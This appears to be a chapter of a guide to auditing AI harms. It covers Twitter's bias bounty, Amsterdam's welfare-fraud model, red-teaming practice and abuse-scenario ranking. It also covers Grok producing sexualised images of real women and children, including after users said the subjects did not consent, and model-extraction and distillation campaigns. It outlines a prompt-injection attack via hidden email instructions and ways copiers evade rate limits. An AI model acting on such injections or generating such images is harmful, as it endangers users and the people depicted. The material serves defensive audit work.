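Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won by showing that the model favoured younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely picked people with white hair or in wheelchairs, and that it favoured English over Arabic text in memes and lighter-skinned emojis over darker ones. Collier (2021), in *Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find*, also lists people who wore headscarves among those the model disfavoured. Twitter's own audit had found a preference for White faces but had not tested for these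 other biases.

The judges disagreed over some of the entries. Twitter's scoring gave more points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that the worst harms often fall on small groups, and that the rule would discourage people from investigating harm to groups such as trans people. The organisers seem to have had a related problem, because they hurriedly added honourable mentions for important findings that had scored badly. An audit team that ranks its list by the number of people in each row would have the same problem.

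### Amsterdam asks, and carries on

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would pick out welfare applications for investigation, and it consulted people before using the model on anyone. More than half of the city's investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, and an investigator can demand bank statements or turn up at an applicant's home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did investigate, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

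The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as total assets and previous benefits, and the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. In autumn 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates. Its members distrusted the idea from the start. In March 2022, after two more meetings, they advised the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

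The council also objected to particular variables, including age, and to the lack of democratic control, according to the city's account of the project on openresearch.amsterdam. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project. The council had said that the city shouldn't do this at all, but the city treated the advice as a list of things to fix.

Next came the tests for bias, for which the city had to decide what would count as unfair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first model under several definitions, three of which are shown here:

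| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against foreigners by the first two measures and against the Dutch by the third. The city chose the first to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly. It rejected the third as more about efficiency than harm to vulnerable groups. That seems right, but an applicant who has done nothing wrong might have preferred the second, which shows the widest gap. Choosing a measure also means choosing whose interests to protect, which the city can't settle with statistics.

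The team adjusted the weight of each past case in training until the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had nearly disappeared. In 2023, it ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The model also flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, since more than half the training cases had deserved investigation, while the city's caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have fixed this, but the low threshold wouldn't explain why the bias reversed.

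Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the fix for nationality bias widened the gap. The city later said its bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children, though parents would have been an obvious group to include on a list of the people affected.

The two accounts of the pilot differ. On openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found more investigations and hardly any improvement in accuracy. Lighthouse used totals that the city calculated, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city puts the cost at roughly €500,000,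 plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

Ending the pilot returned the decisions to caseworkers, and the city's own analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. That finding complicates the view that the council was right and the city should have listened. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center that ending the pilot was also a decision, and a slightly evasive one. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, agreed that the old system discriminated and said the council had always thought so.

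Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. The city's plan didn't include those people either.

### Whose interests does red teaming serve?

The question of whose interests were assumed also applies to the testing itself. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study of how people red-team generative AI, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues at the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They wanted to know whose interests red teaming protects, who decides what counts as bad behaviour by a model, and whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

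In most of the exercises, an organiser gathered some critical thinkers, gave them access to a model, had them try to make it misbehave, and used the results to fix it and to test later models. The organiser had usually settled the important questions before the public arrived. Singh and colleagues object that the public can only judge existing systems and has no direct say in those still under development. A participant can report that a chatbot insulted somebody, but has no obvious way to report that a school shouldn't be using one.

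They want red teamers to examine the organisation that built the model and the society that will use it, as well as the model's answers. They also want companies to start from people's everyday experience of harm, early enough to change the design. They still see some value in the public events because these teach people how the models fail. Interviews and observation are a good way to learn how organisers think, but they can't show how many harms the usual format misses.

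Asking early doesn't guarantee that the advice will decide the matter. In Amsterdam, the council saw Smart Check well before the pilot, but it had the right to advise and no power to stop the project, and officials had already been working on the idea for about two years. The city discontinued the council in 2024. An audit report could at least record what each group asked for, what the company did about it and why, so that others can read about any refusal.

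Participation can also be a way of getting work done cheaply. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team behind the contest, said that companies were "essentially getting free labor" from users who tested their systems. The prizes were partly meant to correct this, but they didn't do much. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* reports that five winners shared $7,000 and more than two dozen other entries won no cash. It adds that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm that anyone could already test by posting pictures. For some systems, the work is also distressing.

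The people who take part also may not represent those who don't. Someone who enters a contest about a machine learning model has a free week and probably some technical confidence. A council of 15 can't speak for all of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system to ever give their approval. Recipients might reply that they had good reason to be emotional, because the national government, with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

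### Does it matter who is on the team?

Vallor's argument for outside input assumes that people with different lives notice different risks. This is plausible, and the Twitter contest is the most direct evidence for it among these cases. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that entrants identified harms to veterans, religious groups, disabled people, the elderly and people who write in non-Western languages, all beyond the company's previous work. Twitter had expected entrants' "lived experiences" to reveal problems that its own staff would miss, and considered this confirmed. Some of the successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

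The evidence doesn't fully support Twitter's conclusion. The outsiders had different backgrounds from the company's team, but there were also many more of them, they could start from a published audit and its code, and the contest asked them for harms that the audit had left out. Twitter's researchers might have found the age bias themselves if someone had asked them to look for it. The company also doesn't match each finding to the background of the person who made it, so readers can't tell whether, for example, it was disabled entrants who thought of wheelchairs.

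A fair test would give several teams the same system, time and instructions, vary only their members, and compare their findings with a list of known faults. The Amsterdam case can't replace such a test. Benefit recipients objected to the use of age, which the developers had included, but journalists with access to the city's data found the bias against parents.

Knowledge of the subject probably matters too. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that choosing a better target for a model takes deep knowledge of the field, and someone who knows how hospitals bill patients is more likely to ask what a low bill means. That is their judgement from one project. Until there is better evidence, a company has reason to recruit widely for an audit, but it shouldn't treat a varied team as proof that it has found everyone the system affects.

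## Building and ranking abuse scenarios

Some of the people a system affects will want to misuse it, and they are unlikely to reveal their plans in focus groups. An audit team therefore has to imagine what they might do and write it down as abuse scenarios. Each scenario describes who would misuse the system, how they would do it in general terms, what they would gain and who would be harmed.

Vallor introduces the tool on terrible people by quoting Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on why engineers keep having to fix the internet: "it didn't occur to us that there were criminals". Vallor asks who will want to abuse or steal the product, and also who will use it with "alarming stupidity/irrationality". The team then looks for anything in the design that rewards or helps these people and for ways to remove it.

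In Vallor's example, designers at the fictional Company F, which makes baby monitors, have an idea for a tracking tag in a child's shirt collar. An app would show parents, babysitters and daycare workers where the child is, and the child could press the collar to call them. When the designers do the exercise, they realise that some parents would leave small children at home alone, trusting the app to warn them of trouble. Predators might use the signal to find unattended children. Anyone could hide a tag in the collar of a partner, an employee or a teenager. The designers shelve the project until they can restrict the collar to appropriate uses.

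The parent who goes out is probably the hardest of these people to design against, because that parent is a paying customer whose collar is working properly, and better encryption wouldn't help.

Company F can easily shelve the collar because nobody owns one yet, so it never has to find out whether a predator could pick up the signal, or whether a jealous partner would use the collar when other trackers are available. A team auditing a collar that families already use would need to know, because it has to decide which abuse to tackle first.

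### Writing a scenario down

Scenarios are easier to compare if the team writes them all in the same format. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the five-part format that Microsoft's AI red team uses. The table below fills in the five parts for the paper's example of a scammer attacking an email assistant, and the last column does the same for Company F's collar.

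| Part | Email assistant | Tracking collar |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's emails | The tag and its app |
| Actor | A scammer | A jealous partner |
| Tactics | Sends an email containing hidden instructions | Hides the tag in someone's clothes |
| Weakness | The model has trouble telling its instructions from the text it is reading | Nothing limits the tag to children |
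| Impact | The user follows a malicious link and may lose data | The partner can follow the victim's movements |

Microsoft's testers also record the exact steps needed to reproduce an attack. Engineers need these steps to fix the problem, but an audit team should leave them out of any version it circulates widely.

The actor does not have to mean harm. Microsoft's team plays both attackers and ordinary chatbot users who run into a failure by accident, so the format can also cover Company F's careless parent.

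The format has no line for the victim or for what the actor gains. In one of Microsoft's own case studies, the impact is "Generation of illegal content", which leaves out whoever the content hurts. The format may be enough for an engineer who has to fix the model, but a harm audit needs both lines, because the victim may be someone who has never used the product, and the gain helps show how hard the actor will try.

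Although impact comes last in the format, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start there and work backwards to how someone could cause it. They find that a team starting from a favourite attack is less likely to produce results that matter outside the laboratory. To identify the impacts, they ask what the system can do and where people use it. For example, a small model that can't read encoded text doesn't need testing with encoded instructions, and a model poses far more risk when summarising patients' records than when helping someone write fiction.

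Working backwards from the impact would have helped Company F. The wrong person could learn where a child is through the app as well as through the signal. A babysitter who still has access after leaving the job could use the app without any technical skill. Company F's designers didn't think of this case, although babysitters were among the intended customers.

Microsoft's testers also recommend trying simple methods first, since real attackers usually do. This advice comes from experience with more than 100 products, but Microsoft hasn't published a comparison with teams that started with complex ones.

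### Could it happen, and does it?

A well-written scenario can still be far-fetched. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, AIES 2024) assesses likelihood in three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

| Stage | Question | Evidence | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | Testers, or other AI models, try to make it happen once | Whether a better attempt would have worked |
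| Performance | How well does it do it? | Benchmarks, experiments, comparison with existing tools | Whether the results hold outside the laboratory |
| Observed use | Do people do it? | The company's monitoring, journalism, incident databases | How many cases nobody detects |

A single success shows that an abuse is plausible, and the team may decide that a near miss is enough. Failure is harder to interpret, because a better prompt, extra tools or further training might bring out an ability the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest adding a safety margin, as engineers do, by treating the abuse as plausible if modest further training could give the model the ability.

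The performance stage is about whether the system would be useful to an abuser. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and policymakers took notice. But the exercise did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary search engine, so it could not show that the chatbot made anything easier. Later studies that made this comparison had less clear results.

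In an experiment closer to real conditions, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators' offices answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often, which suggests that someone could cheaply fake a wave of public opinion. The experiment doesn't show that anyone would, and researchers can't ethically test that by giving a propaganda agency a new model.

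At the third stage, investigators ask what the abuse consists of in practice, who commits it and how often. The answers may differ from what they expected. In the 1980s, American analysts worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. The abusers whom investigators catch may also differ from the ones they miss, which would bias the findings. A new model may also attract people who had no use for the old one.

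The stages follow the order of a product's life, but a harm audit should start with the third stage because people are already using the system. The team may immediately find evidence of real abuse in complaints and logs, in which case it doesn't need to establish that the abuse is possible. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that real investigations move back and forth between the stages.

### Putting the scenarios in order

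A ranking should reflect severity as well as likelihood. Vallor classes some risks as "no-go", which means that the team must abandon the project, and others as "remote but too serious to ignore". The second label keeps a terrible but unlikely outcome from being ranked too low, which can happen when a team multiplies likelihood and severity scores.

A team can therefore sort the scenarios by severity and use the three stages to decide how to respond. If an abuse is severe and people already commit it, the team can't wait for more research before fixing it. If testers have managed it but nobody has seen it in use, the team needs a performance test and someone to watch the logs. A mild abuse that the model can't yet carry out can stay on the list with a review date, in case the next model can.

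### Grok's picture editor

In January 2026, Elon Musk's xAI owned both the chatbot Grok and X, formerly Twitter, where Grok has a public account. According to The Independent, X had introduced a feature on 29 December that let users alter real photographs. Anyone could ask Grok to change a picture, and the chatbot posted the result publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged. Users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

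The table below is part of a list a team could have written the day before launch. The rows were invented with hindsight, but the third column contains only facts available at the time.

| Actor and gain | Who would suffer | Known before launch | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants to humiliate an acquaintance | The acquaintance, even without an X account | One deepfake forum hosted 43,000 sexual videos in 2023 | Urgent |
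| Someone who wants sexual images of a child | The child | British law already required platforms to assess this risk | No-go until the company can prevent it |
| A user who joins a craze to get attention | Whoever is in the photograph | Grok's account on X is public | Urgent |
| A fraudster who fakes a celebrity's endorsement | People who believe it | Scammers already did this in advertisements | Test before launch |

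Like the parent with the collar, a user who joins a craze may not think of it as abuse. Such users may account for much of what followed, though we can't tell their motives from the published counts.

In the first three rows, the person harmed may not be the one using Grok. Some of the women in the pictures were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary X users. But people without X accounts can also appear in photographs, so better user settings could not have protected everyone. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X's risk reports addressed the protection of minors mainly through age checks and controls on minors' access to the platform. Those measures don't protect a child whose picture an adult uploads.

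Testers could have established plausibility with one supervised attempt. The performance stage would have been harder because software for making fake nudes already existed, and testers who compared only the pictures might have concluded that Grok added little. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, argues that earlier tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. A useful test would have had to cover the whole service, including Grok's public replies.

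Evidence of actual use was available within days. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud analysed 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. X had the full record, so it could have checked sooner.

### How many images?

The figure of 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days comes from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). They got the total from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days.

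The reporters then ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, all from the first week of January. One model detected images containing women, and the other classified those images as sexual or not. The reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexual images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives a larger estimate of 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including images of men and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group took a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images and, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. The group's definition of sexualised images includes those of anyone in underwear or swimwear.

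The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Any mistakes in judging ages would add to that uncertainty.

Neither count shows how many of the people had consented. The campaign group said it had not examined the original photographs or the requests, according to Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*. Its definition of a sexualized image would include Musk's picture of himself. The OECD incident database entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), nevertheless describes all 3 million as non-consensual, in a summary that the site labels as AI-generated. An auditor who relies on such databases for evidence of observed use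 should check the original count.

The uncertainty hardly affects the ranking, because a team that learned of 101 such images of children would have had enough reason to switch the feature off.

### What X changed

Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell sharply after X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January. A fee probably deters people joining in for fun more than it deters determined abusers. About a week later, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing.

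After that, Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X's new rules also didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. A team working backwards from the impact would have looked for these other routes to the same harm.

Images already in circulation were also a problem. According to Particle News, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

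Later tests suggest that the fix was incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images after users told it the subjects did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, *X continues to host CSAM content*, 2026). X says it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

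### The investigations

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create. According to the announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether it wrote a special risk assessment for those functions and sent it to the Commission before deploying them.

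The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle urged the Commission to be firm. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one, X calls child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave a product out of an assessment by calling it a separate service.

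Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its own case on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so the investigation concerns only X. Ofcom then announced a "behavioural audit", in which its researchers use X and Grok through accounts and devices it controls.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including its duty to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. It set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content after X closed a gap in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) remains open, and the regulator plans another update by the end of the year. If it finds grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before it decides.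 The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Courts will also have to decide who is to blame. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reports that several plaintiffs hold Grok directly responsible for naked images based on photographs of them as children. Musk said that users who made illegal material would "suffer consequences". According to Masnick and Bode of the technology site Techdirt, police have arrested some of these users, in certain cases after reports from X, and xAI sued one in July. An abuse scenario lists the actor and the weakness separately, so an audit team can record what each contributed without waiting for a court ruling.

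### Are the lists endless, or obvious only afterwards?

Engineers can fairly object that they could go on inventing abuse scenarios forever. Goldstein and Sastry concede that a general-purpose system has an "almost endless universe" of possible misuses, and that their method helps only with those somebody has thought of. To choose which misuses to consider, they suggest consulting experts and lists of known risks, and studying how people misused earlier technology.

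A list of abuse scenarios is easier to manage if it starts from impacts. People could misuse a picture editor in thousands of ways, but they could do far fewer kinds of serious harm with it, because many methods lead to the same harm. The team can stop when new scenarios no longer add a new impact, victim or repair. It may stop too early, which is one reason to repeat the exercise.

The kind of abuse Grok was used for was foreseeable, despite the other objection, that it looks obvious only in hindsight. Britain's Online Safety Act had required platforms to guard against both intimate image abuse and child abuse material since March 2025, nine months before the feature appeared. Anyone looking for past misuse of similar tools would also have found the deepfake forum.

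The objection is stronger when applied to scale. A team could have predicted the abuse and still not guessed that the company's owner would help start the craze. The actors on such lists tend to be outsiders, and few employees would suggest adding their boss.

A company has even less reason to say that an abuse was obvious only in hindsight once that abuse has become routine. On 3 December the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused Meta of not properly assessing tactics that scammers had used repeatedly on Facebook and Instagram, such as fake endorsements of investments by public figures. The Commission says the risk appeared in Meta's first four annual reports and remained largely unchanged. Meta can still contest these findings. If they stand, Meta didn't need to imagine these scams, because scammers were already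 buying advertisements from it.

A longer list might not have helped at X either. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and believes the missing safeguards were a choice. If so, the failure was more like the one at Vallor's game company, whose staff foresaw the problems but never dealt with them.

Still, Grok is a poor test of how well such lists work in general, because the abuse there did happen. Most scenarios never come true, and a team that spends its time on them may neglect duller problems, as the hospital teams did when they overlooked missed doses. A company could learn more by dating each list, locking it against edits, and comparing it a year later with the complaints and logs. The comparison would need to count both the abuses the team missed and the scenarios for which nobody found any evidence.

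## Estimating what could be stolen and at what cost

Some abusers want to steal from a system rather than use it to hurt people. To judge how likely theft is, an audit team has to know what the system holds and whether taking it would be worth the effort. The team looks for five main things.

| What someone could take | Who would want it | Access they need | Who suffers | What a reviewer can check |
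|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | Rivals, states, criminals | The company's servers, or an employee who can reach them | The owner, and anyone harmed by a copy running without safeguards | Who opened the files, and how many copies exist |
| The model's abilities | Rival developers | An ordinary account, or thousands of them | The owner, and possibly the public | Similar requests across many accounts; contract terms on training rival models |
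| The training data | Rivals, data brokers | The storage, or sometimes only the chatbot | People whose words or records are in it | Answers that repeat long passages; the licences for the data |
| Users' data | Fraudsters, stalkers, other AI developers | The servers, or a middleman who passes messages on | Users and the people they mention | Who exports conversations; whether suppliers may keep or sell them |
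| Paid access | Resellers, criminals, people in countries where the service isn't sold | A stolen password, bank card or key | Whoever gets the bill | Sudden jumps in use; who is liable for fraud |

If the panda's maker rents its language model, it has no weights to steal, but a thief could still take the children's recordings and the maker's key. The key is a string of characters that lets software use the supplier's model at the maker's expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that makes the Claude models, describes criminals who stole firms' AI keys through their software vendors. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A yearly audit would probably have missed this, but someone checking the bill daily might have noticed.

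### Copying a model by asking it questions

Stealing a model's weights requires breaking in, but anyone with an account can start copying its abilities by collecting its answers. Collecting answers for this purpose is called model extraction, and training a new model on them is called distillation.

Florian Tramèr and four co-authors made the problem widely known in 2016 with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They copied small models hosted on Amazon's and BigML's machine learning services, using between 650 and about 4,000 queries for each. The services returned a confidence score with every prediction. For the simplest models, each score gave an equation in the model's hidden parameters, so an attacker with enough scores could solve for all of them. Hiding the scores slowed copying but didn't prevent it.

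A modern language model has far too many parameters for an attacker to recover them all through queries. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two older OpenAI models for under $20, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on ChatGPT queries and obtained more than 10,000 passages the model had memorised from its training data. An auditor therefore can't assume that training data is safe just because it is stored securely.

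In distillation, the copier trains a different model to answer as the original does, without recovering any of the original's weights. The copy is usually worse, but it may be good enough to sell. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports on a memo in which the White House concedes that foreign copiers can't replicate the full capabilities of American models but says they sell similar ones for less.

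### When copying pays

A simple test of plausibility is that theft pays when

V > Q + p × L

where V is the value the copier gains, Q is the cost of the queries, p is the chance of being caught and L is what the copier would then lose.

The cost of the queries is the easiest part to estimate. Suppose someone copying a model wants 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). At $10 per million tokens, those 10 billion tokens cost $100,000, or one cent per answer. The questions also cost money, but usually less.

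A stolen ability is worth what the copier would otherwise have spent developing it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A copier gains less than this, because it still has to train its own model and will learn only what its questions covered. If the ability is worth $5 million and the copier has a one-in-five chance of being caught and losing $10 million, its expected loss is $2 million, and copying is still clearly profitable. The chance of being caught would have to reach 49% before copying stopped paying.

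That $10 million is the least certain number, and it is probably too high. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin (2026) that US companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US government's plans will frighten Chinese labs either. If the only penalty is losing some fake accounts, even certain detection won't deter anyone.

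The test works less well for states. RAND warns against estimating security by the price of an attack, because a state has often paid for its tools already and can reuse them cheaply. A state may also want a model for reasons other than profit.

The test also measures the thief's gain, which can be much smaller than the victim's loss. A recording of one child talking to a panda may be worth pennies to a data broker and a great deal to a stalker, and the formula leaves out the family's loss. An auditor can use the formula to judge how likely a theft is, but has to judge its severity separately.

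### The copying campaigns reported in 2026

On 12 February, Google reported that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign as it happened. If each answer cost one cent, the campaign would have cost about $1,000.

In a memo to a US House committee the same day, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees being used to hide where requests came from, The News reports. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

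Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published later that month, attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs of further campaigns and published counts for five of them. The last column below applies the price of one cent per answer.

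| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Cost at one cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | $1.51 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | $230,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | $121,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | $34,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | $4,000 |

The true costs could be several times higher, because many requests were for long programming tasks. They could also be lower if, as Anthropic says, the labs reached Claude mostly through resellers who open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, because somebody else would then have paid part of the bill.

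Patterns across many requests, rather than any single one, exposed the copiers. Anthropic's February post quotes a typical prompt, which asks for a careful data analysis and would look harmless on its own. It became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and timing. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which few ordinary customers would do.

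Anthropic named the culprits using IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. An auditor would want this sort of evidence, but Anthropic holds nearly all of it, and outsiders can't check it. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Google's report, calling it a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero.

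The US government has since backed the labs. In a joint advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accused six Chinese firms of copying American models on an industrial scale. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list. Caixin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation, so the advisory isn't fully independent confirmation. It is also carelessly written in places. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain this, but the agencies don't say so.

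The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the copied data. At $10 per million tokens, a billion tokens of answers costs $10,000, which would hardly change DeepSeek's figure. The missing cost must be mostly what the American labs spent developing the abilities. The advisory makes a fair point about who paid for the progress, but the same comparison shows that copying the abilities costs much less than developing them.

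### Users' conversations

Google says that extraction does not typically put average users at risk, because it neither disrupts the service nor exposes confidential information. That seems right for users of the original model, but users of the copier's own products may be at greater risk.

According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges to train its models. One engineer who thought he was using Kimi exposed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek and Xiaomi fed their users' conversations to Claude.

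Other labs bought conversations. SenseTime's training material included exchanges that middlemen had logged and sold, and Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. Martindale (2026) judges this trade harder to stop than direct querying in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The company that owns the model sees only a paying customer, and the customer doesn't know that anyone is keeping a copy of the conversation.

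An auditor of the panda's maker can learn more from its contracts than from the log. The auditor can list every firm that handles a child's words on their way to and from the model, and check whether each firm's contract forbids it to keep, sell or forward them. The auditor should also ask what right the toy maker has to inspect the firms' records, because a promise not to forward messages is hard to verify from outside.

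### What the defences cost honest users

Rate limits are the most obvious defence. If each account is limited to 100 answers a day, a copier who wants 10 million answers in 90 days needs about 1,100 accounts. At an invented price of $5 per fake account, that adds roughly $5,500. An identity check that raised the price to $100 would add $111,000. This would more than double the cost of the queries, but the total would still be a small fraction of the $5 million gain.

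Usage limits work best against copiers who use each account heavily. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. But Xiaomi's 400,000 requests came from more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days, an average of about 13 a day per account. A limit low enough to stop that would make the service useless to any programmer. Limits are still useful because they force copiers to run many accounts, and coordinated accounts are easier to notice. The three agencies suggest comparing usage with the subscription price and watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

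Detection raises p, and it can also reduce V if it cuts the copier off very early. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation gives a large improvement with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

Detectors also make mistakes. Suppose a detector monitors a million honest accounts and 5,000 fraudulent ones run by copiers. If it flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones, it will flag 4,500 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones. Anthropic doesn't say in its two reports how many people it has banned by mistake, and an auditor should ask for that number along with the number of attacks stopped.

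The mistakes matter more under another of the agencies' recommendations, that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. A customer who loses an account knows to complain, but one who gets slightly worse answers may never find out. Outside auditors are at particular risk, because sending a thousand versions of the same question from several accounts looks a lot like copying. An auditor given altered responses could report faults that no ordinary user would see, or miss faults that ordinary users do see.

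Other defences make the answers less valuable. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training a rival but also tells honest users less about how it reached an answer. Identity checks are hardest on people without the right documents, and they leave the company holding passport data that someone might steal. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes copiers exploited most often, so stopping Alibaba also makes access harder for students and small firms.

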